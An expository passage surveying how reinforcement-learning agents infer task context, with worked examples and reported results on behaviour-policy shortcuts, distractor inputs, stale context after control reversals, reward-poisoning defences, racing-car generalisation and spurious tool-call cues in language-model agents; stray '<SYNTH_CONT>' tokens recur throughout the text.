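The encoder should give the same answer for a task M whichever policy collected the context data. For any two collectors π and π′,

P(z | M, π) = P(z | M, π′)

No encoder can achieve this for every collector, since a robot that never moves may collect no useful evidence. The realistic aim is for z to depend on the rewards and dynamics in the data, not on the collector's habits.

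Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, express the aim in terms of mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Following an earlier method called UNICORN, they split the context data X into the part that the collector influences directly, X_b = (s, a), and the part that the task determines once the state and action are given, X_t = (r, s′). Then

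I(z; X) = I(z; X_t | X_b) + I(z; X_b)

The encoder should make the first term large and the second small, but it can't always make the second term zero. When the collector nearly always walks towards the goal, any z that correctly identifies the goal also predicts which way the collector walked. A more exact requirement is that z be independent of the collector's behaviour within each task, that is, I(z; X_b | M) = 0.

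The most direct way to meet the requirement is to remove π_task from the calculation. Ma, Zhong and Wang (2025), in *Behavior-agnostic Task Inference for Robust Offline In-context Reinforcement Learning*, argue that most existing methods approximate Bayesian inference under the training distribution, as in the two-direction example. Their alternative, BATI, does without a learned encoder and looks for the task representation that makes the observed dynamics most likely. In its simplest form, a method of this sort chooses

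z = the value that maximises Σ log P(r, s′ | s, a, z)

In the example, only the odds of 12.7 to 1 for west would remain. Ma and colleagues report that BATI outperformed other methods on simulated robots with unfamiliar context data, even when the environment was very noisy. The calculation's accuracy depends on the learned model, which may be inaccurate for actions that the behaviour policy seldom took in a given task.

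### Comparing outcomes of the same action

Yuan and Lu's method, CORRO, keeps the encoder but changes what it compares. It uses contrastive learning, which trains a network to pick out a matching pair from among mismatched ones. CORRO works on single transitions because whole trajectories reveal more about the policy that produced them.

For a transition x from task M, the true match x′ is another transition from the same dataset. Each false match x* has the same state and action as x, but the reward and next state that a different task would have produced. If z, z′ and z* are the encoder's summaries of the three, training maximises the average of

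log [ exp S(z, z′) / Σ exp S(z, z*) ]

where S is the cosine similarity, and the sum runs over all the training tasks, with z′ standing in for z* in the term for M itself. Because x and x* share a state and an action, any resemblance that comes from the collector's choices makes the false matches score higher too. The encoder has to use the rewards and next states to tell them apart.

With a fixed dataset, nobody can check what would have happened in another task, so CORRO has to construct the false matches. One version trains a generative model on all the datasets together and samples outcomes from it. Another adds random noise to the recorded reward, which makes sense only if the tasks differ in their rewards.

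Yuan and Lu tested CORRO on simulated robots and a small navigation task, with 20 training tasks and 20 test tasks per environment. The training data came from the replay buffers of SAC agents, each trained on one task. To test for the shortcut, they kept the test tasks and the trained CORRO agent the same and changed only the source of the context data, which is close to counterfactual evaluation of the collector's behaviour. The clearest results came from Half-Cheetah-Vel, in which a two-legged robot must run at a target speed and returns closer to zero are better.

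| Method | Data from a policy trained on the same task | Data from policies trained on arbitrary tasks | Data from random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline PEARL | −31.2 | −242.7 | −35.4 |
| FOCAL | −38.0 | −204.1 | −41.6 |
| CORRO | −33.7 | −89.7 | −42.9 |
| Encoder trained on the true target speeds | −31.6 | −32.1 | −37.6 |

Offline PEARL trains its encoder along with the policy and has no separate rule for recognising tasks. It did very well with matched data and worst of all with data from other tasks' policies. Random actions did little harm to any method, so an unusual collector isn't enough to cause the failure. The replay buffers probably contained near-random movement from early in training on every task, so such movement didn't indicate any particular speed, while running at another task's target speed indicated the wrong one. The encoder trained on true target speeds was hardly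 affected, so the misleading data still contained enough information to identify the task.

The effect was smaller in other environments. In Ant-Dir, where a four-legged robot must walk in a given direction, FOCAL fell from 109.8 with matched data to 53.5 with shifted data, but offline PEARL fell only from 155.4 to 141.5 and CORRO from 156.8 to 154.7. In two environments where the tasks differed in physical properties such as mass and friction, most average scores changed little.

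CORRO's advantage seems to come mostly from processing one transition at a time, and only partly from the constructed matches. When Yuan and Lu replaced those matches with ordinary transitions from other tasks, the shifted score in Half-Cheetah-Vel fell only from −89.7 to −97.6. When they gave FOCAL the contrastive loss but still had it process whole trajectories, it scored −208.2.

### Training on data from an adversary

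The replay buffers in those experiments covered every stage of learning, so each task's data included many kinds of behaviour. In *Disentangling Policy from Offline Task Representation Learning via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2024) consider a harder and more realistic case, in which only a few policies collect each task's data.

The first experiment uses a pendulum under normal or doubled gravity. The normal-gravity data came from a policy that scored 100, and the double-gravity data from one that scored 50. At test, gravity was normal, but the context data came from a policy that scored 50. An encoder that had learned to recognise the collector's skill would mistake this data for double gravity. The new method represented the test data as closer to normal gravity than FOCAL and a simpler baseline did, and most of the baselines performed poorly.

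The new method, ReDA, first learns a simulator for each training task from the stored data. An adversarial policy πᵃ then acts in these simulators and tries to produce data that the encoder φ will misidentify:

maximise over φ, minimise over πᵃ: average of log [ exp(z·z*) / Σ exp(z·z′) ]

The summaries z and z* come from the same simulated task, and the sum compares z with summaries from the whole set of tasks. Training alternates between the encoder and the adversary. In the two-direction example, an adversary could walk east in both tasks, so the direction of travel would no longer identify the goal. ReDA deals only with tasks that differ in their dynamics, though, not their goals. It penalises the adversary for entering states where the simulators are unreliable, and rewards it for making some progress on the task, because data from pointless movement would be little use.

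The main experiments varied gravity or joint damping for four simulated robots. The context data came either from the trained agent or from policies absent from the training data. Both tests therefore involved some shift from the training data, and there is no score on fully matched data for comparison. The table averages 21 sets of tasks.

| Method | Context data from the trained agent | Context data from unseen behaviour policies |
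|---|---|---|
| FOCAL | 2,232 | 2,042 |
| CORRO | 2,315 | 1,822 |
| Same encoder structure as ReDA, no added data | 2,484 | 2,189 |
| ReDA | 3,073 | 2,845 |

CORRO lost about 21% when the context data came from unseen policies, while ReDA lost about 7%. To test how much the adversary contributed, Jia and colleagues replaced it with a policy that acted at random in the learned simulators. For a walking robot under varying gravity, with data collected by one policy per task, random behaviour raised the score with unseen policies from 834 to 1,198, and the adversary raised it to 1,350. Most of that gain therefore came from adding behaviour that did not depend on the task. With five collectors per task, however, random behaviour gave no improvement, while the full method scored far higher.

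### Penalising what z reveals about the collector

Nakhaeinezhadfard, Scannell and Pajarinen (2024), in *Entropy Regularized Task Representation Learning for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, train the encoder to make the collector's actions hard to predict from z. The information that z carries about the behaviour policy π_β is

I(z; π_β) = H(π_β) − H(π_β | z)

where H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The encoder cannot change H(π_β), so reducing this information means raising H(π_β | z). To estimate this, a generator network learns to imitate the recorded actions, given the state and z. If z reveals the collector, the generator's actions will be much alike. The encoder therefore learns to minimise

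L = −½ log det Σ + λ L_distance

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the generated actions, which measures how widely they spread. L_distance is much like FOCAL's loss, and λ sets its weight.

Both terms are necessary, but they can conflict. If each task has its own collector, removing all information about the collector from z also removes all information about the task. In the two-direction example, giving both tasks the same z is the surest way to hide the direction of travel. The FOCAL-like term prevents this, but it also allows z to keep some information about the collector's habits, in an amount that depends on λ.

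The experiments compared context data from the behaviour policy with data that the agent collected itself. Scores run from 0 for random actions to 100 for an expert trained on the task. CSRO, one of the baselines, also limits the information that z carries about the behaviour policy, but with a different estimate. These results are for new tasks from the same range as the training tasks, with the matched score first:

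| Environment | Offline PEARL | FOCAL | CSRO | Entropy method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant-Goal: reach a point | 99 → 49 | 94 → 77 | 95 → 81 | 108 → 93 |
| Ant-Dir: walk in a direction | 29 → 29 | 61 → 42 | 65 → 55 | 69 → 54 |
| Walker-Mass: varying body mass | 53 → 37 | 54 → 39 | 55 → 46 | 78 → 71 |
| Hopper-Mass: varying body mass | 89 → 88 | 79 → 86 | 84 → 89 | 99 → 100 |

The entropy method usually had the highest score, but in the two Ant environments its score fell about as much as CSRO's or more when the data changed. It already had much of its lead with matched data. The results are good evidence that it learned better task summaries, but weaker evidence that it removed the shortcut.

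If the explanation is right, the entropy term should help more when the expert policies for different tasks differ more. Nakhaeinezhadfard and colleagues also tested this and found that it did, with correlations of 0.75 for tasks in the training range and 0.69 for tasks outside it. With so few environments, neither correlation was significant at the usual 5% level.

### Predicting what happens next

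A world model is a learned simulator that predicts what will follow an action. In MetaSTAR, Qian and colleagues train one world model on all the tasks and take z from it. Each observation consists of the current state and the previous reward. One network compresses the observations, and a Transformer uses the compressed observations and the actions to predict the next compressed observation. Because the model is given the action, predicting what the collector would do doesn't help, so the model has to learn how the task responds to the action.

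Qian and colleagues prove that, under a calibration assumption, if the prediction loss is at most ε, the total variation distance between the distributions of z under any two behaviour policies is less than √(2ε). Total variation distance is never more than 1, so the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.5. The training loss does not push prediction error below 1, where the bound is about 1.41, so training does not itself make the guarantee informative. In the losses as written, z also appears only in an added FOCAL-style term, so the prediction loss affects z indirectly, through the shared Transformer.

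The experiments used 30 training tasks and 10 test tasks per environment. The table shows returns averaged over three random seeds, first with context data from stored datasets and then with context data the agent collected itself. UNICORN trains its encoder partly by predicting rewards and next states from z.

| Environment | FOCAL | UNICORN | MetaSTAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant-Dir | 194 → 115 | 210 → 140 | 236 → 230 |
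| Cheetah-Vel: run at a target speed | −36 → −57 | −32 → −56 | −33 → −60 |
| Walker-Param: varying physical properties | 116 → 84 | 103 → 117 | 140 → 139 |
| Point-Robot-Sparse: reach a point, rare rewards | 28 → 5 | 40 → 6 | 42 → 21 |

MetaSTAR's score barely fell in Ant-Dir, where the direction of travel is an obvious cue. CORRO scored 149 there with its own data. But MetaSTAR was no better than the others in Cheetah-Vel, and it lost half its score in Point-Robot-Sparse. MetaSTAR also trains its policy on imagined experience, with a penalty for overvaluing unfamiliar actions, so the scores do not isolate the effect of a better z. Removing the world-model objective generally reduced performance, which suggests the objective contributed to the result.

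### Mistaking bad luck for a lack of skill

In-context reinforcement learning usually has no separate encoder. Algorithm Distillation, for example, trains a Transformer on records of other agents learning their tasks, from poor first attempts to skilled play. Given its own history in a new task, the Transformer should continue the pattern of improvement without any change to its weights.

The data collector here is an agent at some stage of learning, so the Transformer can pick up the collector's skill level along with the task. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Monotonic Improvement in In-Context Reinforcement Learning* that this leads to "contextual ambiguity". One unlucky action can make the model's recent history look like a weaker agent's. The model then acts like a weaker agent, which makes its history worse. The history is misleading even though, unlike a stale context,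 it is up to date.

In Dark Room, a grid world with a hidden goal, the model's returns did not rise steadily as they had in the training data, and in some tasks they fell and never recovered. In Minigrid, a set of small grid-based puzzles, the researchers counted how often the reward fell by at least 5% from one episode to the next. For Algorithm Distillation, the average ranged from 2.1% to 15.8% of episodes across six types of task.

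Their remedy gives the model a separate estimate of how well an agent could do with the information collected so far. In training, the estimate is the return of the policy that produced the history. At test time, one version predicts the estimate from the history, and another raises it on a fixed schedule.

The scheduled version made drops less frequent in all six task types, from 4.9% to 0.6% in Unlock but only from 15.8% to 13.7% in the largest maze. The history-based version had a slightly higher average return in most task types, but in one of them its rewards dropped in 5.2% of episodes, compared with 3.7% for the baseline. These results fit the explanation, because an unlucky action can distort an estimate based on history but not a schedule. However, the measure also counts drops caused by chance. A more direct test would be to change one action in an otherwise identical history and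 compare what the model does next.

### When the data cannot separate collector and task

All the offline methods need some variation in behaviour that does not depend on the task. Suppose one collector only walks east, another only walks west, and every recorded step earns a reward of 1. The data could come from two tasks with goals in opposite directions, or equally from a single task that rewards any movement, recorded by two collectors with different habits. No encoder can distinguish these cases, because the data do not show what a step west would have earned in the first collector's task.

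CORRO had a similar problem in its navigation task, where the collectors headed in different directions and their data hardly overlapped. For a given action, the generative model could only reproduce the outcome from the task whose data contained it, and the agent scored −9.4 with both matched and shifted data. Random play scores about −9 and optimal play about −5. Adding noise to the rewards raised the scores to −5.2 with matched data and −6.4 with shifted data, but this assumes that a different reward indicates a different task, which the recorded data alone cannot establish. Yuan and Lu describe an earlier approach that collects data in several tasks with the same policy and relabels the transitions with each task's reward function. This breaks the correlation between collector and task, but it requires access to the environments and their reward functions. Methods that look for rules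 that hold across environments also need such variation.

The published tests probably understate how hard it is to distinguish the task from the data collector. Nearly all of them use simulated walking or running robots, and the collectors are usually SAC agents saved at several stages of training, so the data for different tasks share some clumsy behaviour. A company's records of skilled operators, each doing one job in a settled way, might have very little behaviour in common. The experiments with one collector per task come closest to this case, but their collectors were also simulated agents, and the tasks differed only in gravity or damping.

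## Context inputs that are irrelevant, out of date or corrupted

Even if the data collector's habits do not mislead an encoder, the policy's context can still be faulty. It may include entries irrelevant to the task, describe the environment as it used to be, or rest on data that someone has tampered with.

### Distractor variables

People who build a contextual policy often don't know which variables affect the task, so they may include irrelevant ones. *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* (Beukman, Jarvis et al., 2023) tested the effect of these distractor variables in CartPole. The agents received five physical quantities as context, of which only the pole length varied, plus extra entries that had no effect on the cart or the pole. The extra entries were always 1 in training and always 0 in testing.

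An entry that never changes during training cannot correlate with the action, so these distractors were not spurious cues. They can still do harm because training does not push the network to ignore them. Each unit in a network's first layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs and adds a constant. An input that is always 1 adds its weight to that constant, and the network learns to work with the total. When the input becomes 0, the total shifts. If the weights are independent and similar in size, switching off 100 such inputs typically shifts the total about ten times as much as switching off one.

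Beukman and colleagues compared three ways of giving a policy its context, with similar numbers of parameters and the same training algorithm, SAC:

- Concat appends the context to the state and feeds both into one network.
- cGate processes state and context separately, then multiplies the two sets of features element by element.
- The Decision Adapter uses a hypernetwork, a network whose output is the weights of another network. The hypernetwork H reads the context c and sets the weights of a small module A inside the policy. The module adjusts the features x that the policy has computed from the state:

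x′ = x + A(x; H(c))

Concat, cGate and the Decision Adapter all scored close to the maximum without distractors, and a single distractor made little difference. As the number of distractors grew, the scores of Concat and cGate fell sharply, while the Decision Adapter's stayed fairly stable. The Decision Adapter still did better with 100 distractors than Concat did with 20. The pattern was similar when the distractors varied a little around 1 in training and around 0 at test, and in a harder task with a four-legged robot of varying mass. Each condition had 16 seeds.

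The hypernetwork also reads the distractors, so the design does not make it immune to them. One possible reason for its robustness is that the x in the formula carries the state past the adapter unchanged, but the comparison does not establish this. When noise made the relevant entries wrong, the Decision Adapter lost its advantage and performed about as well as Concat. Its performance fell as the noise increased.

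None of these distractors predicted the right action, whereas the extra features in the earlier CartPole experiment encoded it. An architecture that performs well despite irrelevant entries may still learn to rely on entries that predict the right action only in training.

### Information that control needs

Another approach is to compress the context until only the useful part is left. Gu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Observations Meet Actions*, distinguish two standards for the summary Z that an encoder makes from a window O of recent states and actions. The summary is observation-sufficient if it keeps everything that the window reveals about the context C:

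I(C; Z) = I(C; O)

The summary Z is control-sufficient if some policy given only the state and Z can achieve as much reward as the best policy given the true context. In the hidden-goal grid, a summary that gives the goal's side and the floor colour could meet both standards. A summary that gives only the side would still be control-sufficient.

The standard tool for such compression is the information bottleneck. For an input X and a target Y, it chooses the encoder that minimises

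β I(X; Z) − I(Z; Y)

The first term penalises every bit that Z retains from the input, and the second favours bits that help predict the target. The constant β sets the balance between them. If the target is the whole context, the objective favours keeping the floor colour. For Z to keep only the information needed for control, the target must be something that control depends on, such as the value of each action. Encoding the floor colour then increases the penalty without improving the prediction, provided that Z already identifies the goal's side.

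Gu and colleagues' algorithm, BCPO, puts a bottleneck encoder in front of an ordinary off-policy learner. They report that it matched or beat other methods on simulated control tasks with changing physical parameters, used fewer samples, and kept performing well far outside the training range.

But a bottleneck provides no way to tell that a cue is spurious if the cue helps in training. In the worked example, where the sensor reading is 90% accurate and the floor colour is 95% accurate, a one-bit encoder would perform best in training by keeping the colour. Compression removes distractors that don't help the policy earn reward, but it can make the policy rely more on a rewarded shortcut.

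Gu and colleagues also claim that an encoder which loses information about the context must misidentify it more often, by an amount proportional to the loss. Their proof uses a lower bound where it needs an upper one, and the claim does not hold in general. For example, an encoder could pass on its best guess but not its confidence, which loses information without making the guess less accurate. The policy may still need that confidence so that it can test its controls before relying on an uncertain guess.

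An encoder can't recover information that its window of recent steps doesn't contain. If a robot's mass shows only in how it accelerates over several steps, for example, a one-step window is too short. Gu and colleagues therefore suggest lengthening the window until the encoder can identify the context well enough. In their setting the context stays fixed for a whole episode, so a longer window never contains less information about it. But if the context can change partway through an episode, a longer window may include more evidence about a context that no longer applies.

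### Stale context

*Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (Benad, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "actuator inversion" for a change that reverses the effect of a command. Its everyday example is a borrowed laptop whose trackpad scrolls the other way.

Suppose an agent has to move a cart to a target, and each command reduces the remaining distance by 10%. If the controls flip and the agent doesn't notice, each command increases the distance by 10% instead. The agent responds to the larger distance with a larger command, which makes the distance grow faster.

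Suppose also that every transition shows clearly which way the controls work, and that the encoder takes a majority vote over the last 20, keeping its old answer if there is a tie. Ten steps after the flip, the vote is tied at ten old transitions and ten new ones. The answer changes only after the 11th step, when the distance is already 2.9 times what it was. An encoder that weights all its experience equally, including 200 steps from before the flip, stays wrong until the 201st step after it. By then the distance would have grown by a factor of about 200 million, so a real machine would have crashed long before.

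Here a single transition contained enough information to correct the mistake, but the encoder failed because it treated old and new evidence alike. If the context never changed during a training episode, treating them alike was correct in training, so training would not have discouraged it.

A shorter memory would solve this problem if the evidence were always clear. But suppose wind or sensor noise makes 30% of transitions point to the wrong direction, and the errors are independent. The table gives the average share of steps on which a majority vote is wrong when the controls flip at regular intervals.

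| Transitions in the vote | Flip every 20 steps | Flip every 200 steps | Flip every 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26% | 17% | 16% |
| 21 | 55% | 8% | 3% |
| 101 | 53% | 26% | 0.5% |

A vote over five transitions recovers quickly when the context flips, but it is wrong 16% of the time even when nothing has changed. A vote over 101 transitions is almost never wrong in a stable context, but it takes about 50 steps to recover from a flip. No fixed length is best in both situations, and the designer may not know how often the context will change after deployment.

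### Inferring when the context changed

SeCBAD, the method that Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2022) introduced in *An Adaptive Deep RL Method for Non-Stationary Environments with Piecewise Stable Context*, adjusts the length of its memory as it goes. It assumes that an episode consists of segments. The context stays the same within a segment, then jumps to a new value at an unpredictable time. At each step, the current segment has either grown by one step or started afresh, and SeCBAD estimates how long it has lasted:

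1. For every possible length, an encoder infers the context from that many recent steps and ignores everything older.
2. A decoder uses each inferred context to predict the newest state and reward. Lengths that lead to good predictions become more probable.
3. SeCBAD picks the most probable length. The policy receives the context inferred from that segment, along with a measure of its uncertainty.

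The probabilities follow from a recursive formula, in which i and k are possible segment lengths:

P(i, data up to now) = sum over k of [P(k, data up to the last step) × P(i | k) × P(newest transition | earlier data in the segment)]

In the example where every transition is clear, one reversed movement would rule out all segments that began before the flip, so an exact calculation would discard the 200 old steps at once. If 30% of transitions are misleading, the calculation needs more evidence. Suppose the environment has a 1 in 80 chance of drawing a new direction at each step, with both directions equally likely. After a long stable period, six contradictory transitions in a row would make a new six-step segment barely more probable than no change. With the usual mixture of correct and misleading transitions, detection would take roughly 15 steps. That is slower than a vote over 21 transitions,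 but during a long segment SeCBAD can base its estimate on much more data.

Chen and colleagues tested SeCBAD on five tasks in which simulated robots had to follow a changing direction, speed or goal. It scored higher than three other methods: VariBAD, which assumes one context per episode; FANS-RL, which models a context that can change at every step; and PPO with a recurrent network. FANS-RL and recurrent PPO did fairly well when a single transition was enough to reveal the context. When a four-legged robot had to follow a changing direction, the robots trained with the other three methods soon stayed near one spot, while the one trained with SeCBAD turned to follow the new direction.

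Another experiment supports the explanation that old segments confuse the encoder. Chen and colleagues increased the episode length from 100 to 500 steps but kept the average segment length the same, so each episode contained more segments. VariBAD's reward per step fell, while SeCBAD's hardly changed. VariBAD learns its context summary by reconstructing the whole episode. When an episode has five equal segments, only a fifth of it comes from the current context, so VariBAD tends to learn an average of all five.

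SeCBAD was also tested on simulated video calls. A sender may learn to lower the video quality when delay rises, because delay usually means that the network is congested. That response is wrong if the delay rose only because the signal is taking a longer route. Over three seeds, SeCBAD beat the other methods and performed nearly as well as an agent that received the true network conditions. SeCBAD's training used noisy readings of the true context, which a simulator can provide but a real system often can't.

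*Adapt to Environment Sudden Changes by Learning a Context Sensitive Policy* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduces ESCP, which limits how much history its recurrent encoder can read so that old transitions cannot interfere with its estimate of the current context. ESCP also trains the encoder to give nearly the same output throughout a given context, which makes the estimate settle quickly. Because an encoder could do this by giving the same output for every context, another term in the training objective maximises the determinant of a matrix that relates the contexts' encodings. This determinant would be zero if the encodings were identical.

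After a sudden change in a grid world, ESCP adapted ten times faster than earlier meta-reinforcement learning methods. It earned at least as much reward as those methods in the grid world and five simulated robot tasks, including when the parameters changed to values outside the training range. Truncating the history does not remove the trade-off in the table, but training the encoder to give steady outputs should help it make better use of a short history.

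Methods that look for change points have more trouble when the context drifts gradually. In *Online Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Context-Driven Environments*, Hamadanian, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2024) ran an existing change detector on a smoothly varying context. When they made it slightly more sensitive, it detected 34 change points, none of which marked a meaningful boundary. They did not test SeCBAD, which weighs many possible segment lengths instead of relying on a single detection, but it also assumes stable segments, which would be wrong for such data.

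Their paper gives a reason to keep some old data. In a small grid, a trap in the central cell was sometimes active, and the agent could see whether it was. While the trap was active, further training made the agent forget the shorter route through the centre, and it had to relearn that route when the trap went away. Their method keeps old experiences from clearly different contexts and limits how much each update can change the policy's behaviour in those contexts. Old transitions can therefore help preserve what the policy knows about past contexts, even though they can mislead an encoder about the present one.

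### Contexts that need opposite actions

Once an encoder has detected a flip, the policy still has to reverse its behaviour. Benad and colleagues argue that this is difficult for standard policies because they tend to blend the behaviours suited to each context, and averaging "push left" with "push right" results in no push.

DMA*-SH uses an encoder to infer a summary z from a short window of transitions, and trains the encoder only to help predict the next state. A hypernetwork turns z into weights for a small adapter, much as in the Decision Adapter. The prediction model, the policy and the value network all use these adapter weights. Reward does not train the encoder or the hypernetwork, so a correlation between context and reward cannot shape z through reward-based training.

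Benad and colleagues prove that a hypernetwork with an adapter can compute the product of a state and a context exactly, while a standard network that receives the two side by side cannot. A standard network with ReLU units is made of flat pieces, and a product is curved. But the proof assumes that the context varies continuously. If it can only be +1 or −1, and the state s always lies between −B and B, then

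s × c = |s + Bc| − B

and a standard network needs only two hidden units to compute this. The theorem therefore does not show that simple actuator inversion is beyond standard networks, though it may matter when the inferred z is noisy and takes intermediate values.

The experiments included tasks where a single policy could work in every context and tasks where different contexts required different actions, for example because the controls were reversed or swapped. Agents trained on 20 contexts per task, with ten seeds. The scores below are scaled using each task's lowest and highest expected returns and averaged over training and new contexts.

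| Method | Context the policy receives | One policy can suit all contexts | Contexts need different actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | None | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Concat | True context | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Decision Adapter | True context | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| DMA: inferred context appended to state | Inferred | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| DMA*-SH | Inferred | 0.76 | 0.80 |

Most of the gain on the harder tasks came from having any context at all. Benad and colleagues report that DMA*-SH beat domain randomisation by 58.1% on held-out contexts, but that baseline received no context. The 11.5% advantage over Concat is a better measure of how much the design helped.

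The summaries from DMA*-SH contained less information about the true context than those from simpler versions of the method, yet led to higher returns. In one task, the context consisted of an object's mass and whether the controls were reversed. The DMA*-SH summaries distinguished the two control directions but made different masses look more alike, which did little harm because the same actions suited most masses. This result is expected if a control-sufficient summary can omit much of what an observation-sufficient one must keep.

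However, the context generally stayed fixed within each episode, so the encoder's window contained no transitions from an earlier context. The experiments tested whether an agent could handle reversed controls, but didn't measure how quickly it would notice a reversal mid-episode. Benad and colleagues list rapidly shifting dynamics among the method's limitations.

### Corrupted histories

An agent that learns in context infers its task from its recorded history, so if somebody alters the recorded rewards, it may infer the wrong task even though its training was sound. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) studies a defence against this. The defence starts from the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, which learns to predict the best action in a given state from a set of past transitions.

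The defence, AT-DPT, trains the Transformer on corrupted histories. A population of simulated attackers learns to lower the agent's return by altering rewards, with a penalty that limits how much they alter. At the same time, the Transformer learns to predict the best action under the true rewards. This trains it to distinguish reliable evidence from corrupted evidence, which ordinary training on clean histories does not. In the paper's tests with corrupted rewards, AT-DPT outperformed the alternatives, including methods designed for contaminated rewards, and remained effective against a wide range of attacks.

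Training against simulated attackers does not guarantee safety against new ones. In Go, newly trained adversarial opponents defeated every defence that researchers tried. Limiting how many records anyone can alter also helps. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, two false records can change an average over five records by up to 0.4, an average over 20 by up to 0.1, and an average over 200 by up to 0.01.

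A few false records therefore affect an agent with a short memory more, although it also forgets them sooner. Learning to discount surprising rewards may also slow an agent's adaptation after a genuine flip, because the accurate rewards are then the surprising ones. A few unexpected rewards may not be enough for the agent to tell whether the environment has changed or the record is corrupted.

### Inferred context on 100 unseen cars

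Inferred context can still be reliable in general despite these faults. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues (2026) tested it in the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7, which has about 500 cars. They held out the 20% with the most unusual features, such as mass, size and power source, and trained agents on the rest.

SPARC trains two policies together. An expert policy receives the car's true features and learns by reinforcement learning. A second policy receives only recent observations and actions, and its history encoder learns to reproduce the expert's summary of the car. The second policy drives during training, so its encoder learns from the situations its own mistakes lead to. At test time, it drives without the car's features.

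The table gives the percentage of held-out cars that completed a lap on each track, averaged over three seeds. RMA is an earlier method that trains the two policies one after the other. The Oracle receives the true features at test time but no history.

| Method | Grand Valley | Nürburgring | Catalunya Rallycross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation only | 95.2% | 81.9% | 100% |
| Observation and history | 92.6% | 86.7% | 99.3% |
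| RMA | 97.1% | 78.0% | 100% |
| SPARC | 98.1% | 89.0% | 100% |
| Oracle | 90.9% | 89.6% | 85.3% |

On two of the three tracks, SPARC completed laps with more of the unfamiliar cars than the Oracle did, though the Oracle had the correct features. With familiar cars, the Oracle completed laps with more than 99% of them on every track. The Oracle may have learned responses to particular feature values that did not carry over to unusual ones. The comparison doesn't prove this, because SPARC also had a history to work with. The Oracle did better when Grooten and colleagues tested a simulated hopping robot in unfamiliar winds, scoring 1,710 to SPARC's 1,348.

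The policy that saw only the current observation also did well with 95% of the cars on Grand Valley and all of them on Catalunya. One style of driving was therefore good enough for many cars, and context added little. SPARC's clearest gain was on the Nürburgring, a 25-kilometre circuit, where it failed with 11% of the cars, compared with 18% for the policy without context.

Each car stayed the same throughout a lap, so SPARC's history always described the current car. A tyre that burst halfway round would be a harder test, because the encoder would have to stop relying on observations from moments earlier that no longer described the car.

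## Language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning

A language-model agent can usually read its context in the prompt, whereas a racing agent has to infer what car it is driving from how the car responds. The model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When the model is treated as a policy, the state is all the text so far, and each action adds a token. If the agent can use tools, some tokens form a command, such as a search query, and the system adds the tool's output to the text. The user's request stays fixed throughout the episode, so it is part of the context, like gravity or the goal's position in other tasks.

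The prompt also contains much text that is irrelevant to the task, such as formatting tags, file headers and phrases typical of the dataset a question came from. The policy receives this text in the same form as the request, so a designer cannot delete the irrelevant parts from a list of named inputs, as was possible for the decision-tree agents in Pong.

### Rewarding only the final answer

Developers commonly reward these agents only for the final answer, 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Yang and colleagues write the chance of a reward for a prompt x as a sum over the tools T that the agent might choose:

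P(R = 1 | x) = sum over T of π(T | x) × P(R = 1 | x, T)

Suppose the agent answers a maths question correctly 60% of the time whether or not it searches the web first. Its expected reward is then 0.6 however often it searches, so the reward does not discourage searching.

The training algorithm does not separate the tool call from the answer either. Yang and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which generates several responses to each prompt and compares their rewards:

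advantage of a response = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Every token in a response gets the same advantage. Suppose an agent gives eight responses to a maths question, four with a search and four without, and three in each group are right. Each right response has an advantage of about 0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. The advantages of the four responses with a search add up to zero, so training on this question neither encourages nor discourages the search. Something else, such as a habit learned on other questions, can determine whether the agent searches.

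### Tool calls triggered by a tag

Yang and colleagues tested whether a cue in the prompt can create such a habit by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, on 500 factual and 500 maths questions. The agent could search the web, which helps with the factual questions, or run Python code, which helps with the maths. In each training run, they attached a cue to every question of one kind and to none of the other kind.

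Three of the cues suggested searching: a label that seemed to name a web index as the question's source, a "reference" tag, and an instruction to put the final answer between tags, a format common in systems that retrieve documents. In the main experiment, these cues appeared with the factual questions. The test then used maths questions, each with and without the cue. Some came from DeepMath, like the maths questions used in training, and others came from GSM8K, a set of school problems that the agent had not trained on.

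| Cue attached to factual questions in training | Searches on DeepMath, without → with cue | Searches on GSM8K, without → with cue |
|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | 2.7% → 22.6% (+19.9 points) | 0.9% → 40.1% (+39.2 points) |
| "Reference" tag | 1.8% → 9.5% (+7.7 points) | 1.2% → 21.3% (+20.1 points) |
| Answer-format instruction | 1.7% → 23.4% (+21.7 points) | 0.0% → 9.5% (+9.5 points) |

Before training, the same cues raised the search rate by at most 0.4 points. In agents trained on the same questions without a cue, they raised it by at most 1.8 points. The model therefore learned to search in response to a cue only when training paired that cue with questions that called for a search.

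The agent did not need the cue, because the wording of a question already shows whether it is factual or mathematical. But no maths question carried the cue in training, so the agent could not learn that searching in response to it was a mistake. In the T-Maze, too, the settled policy never produced the combination of location and signal that would have corrected it.

Accuracy sometimes fell when the cue was present, but not in proportion to the needless searches. With the web-index label, the agent searched on 40% of GSM8K questions, but its accuracy fell by only 1.4 points, so checking only its answers would hardly have revealed the problem. With the answer-format instruction, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 93.4% to 81.6%, although the search rate rose by only 9.5 points, so the searches are unlikely to explain the whole drop. On DeepMath, accuracy fell from 57.4% to 48.8% with the same instruction.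 The instruction also lowered DeepMath accuracy by 3.6 points in the untrained model and by 5.2 points in the agent trained without a cue, so part of that loss comes from the format itself.

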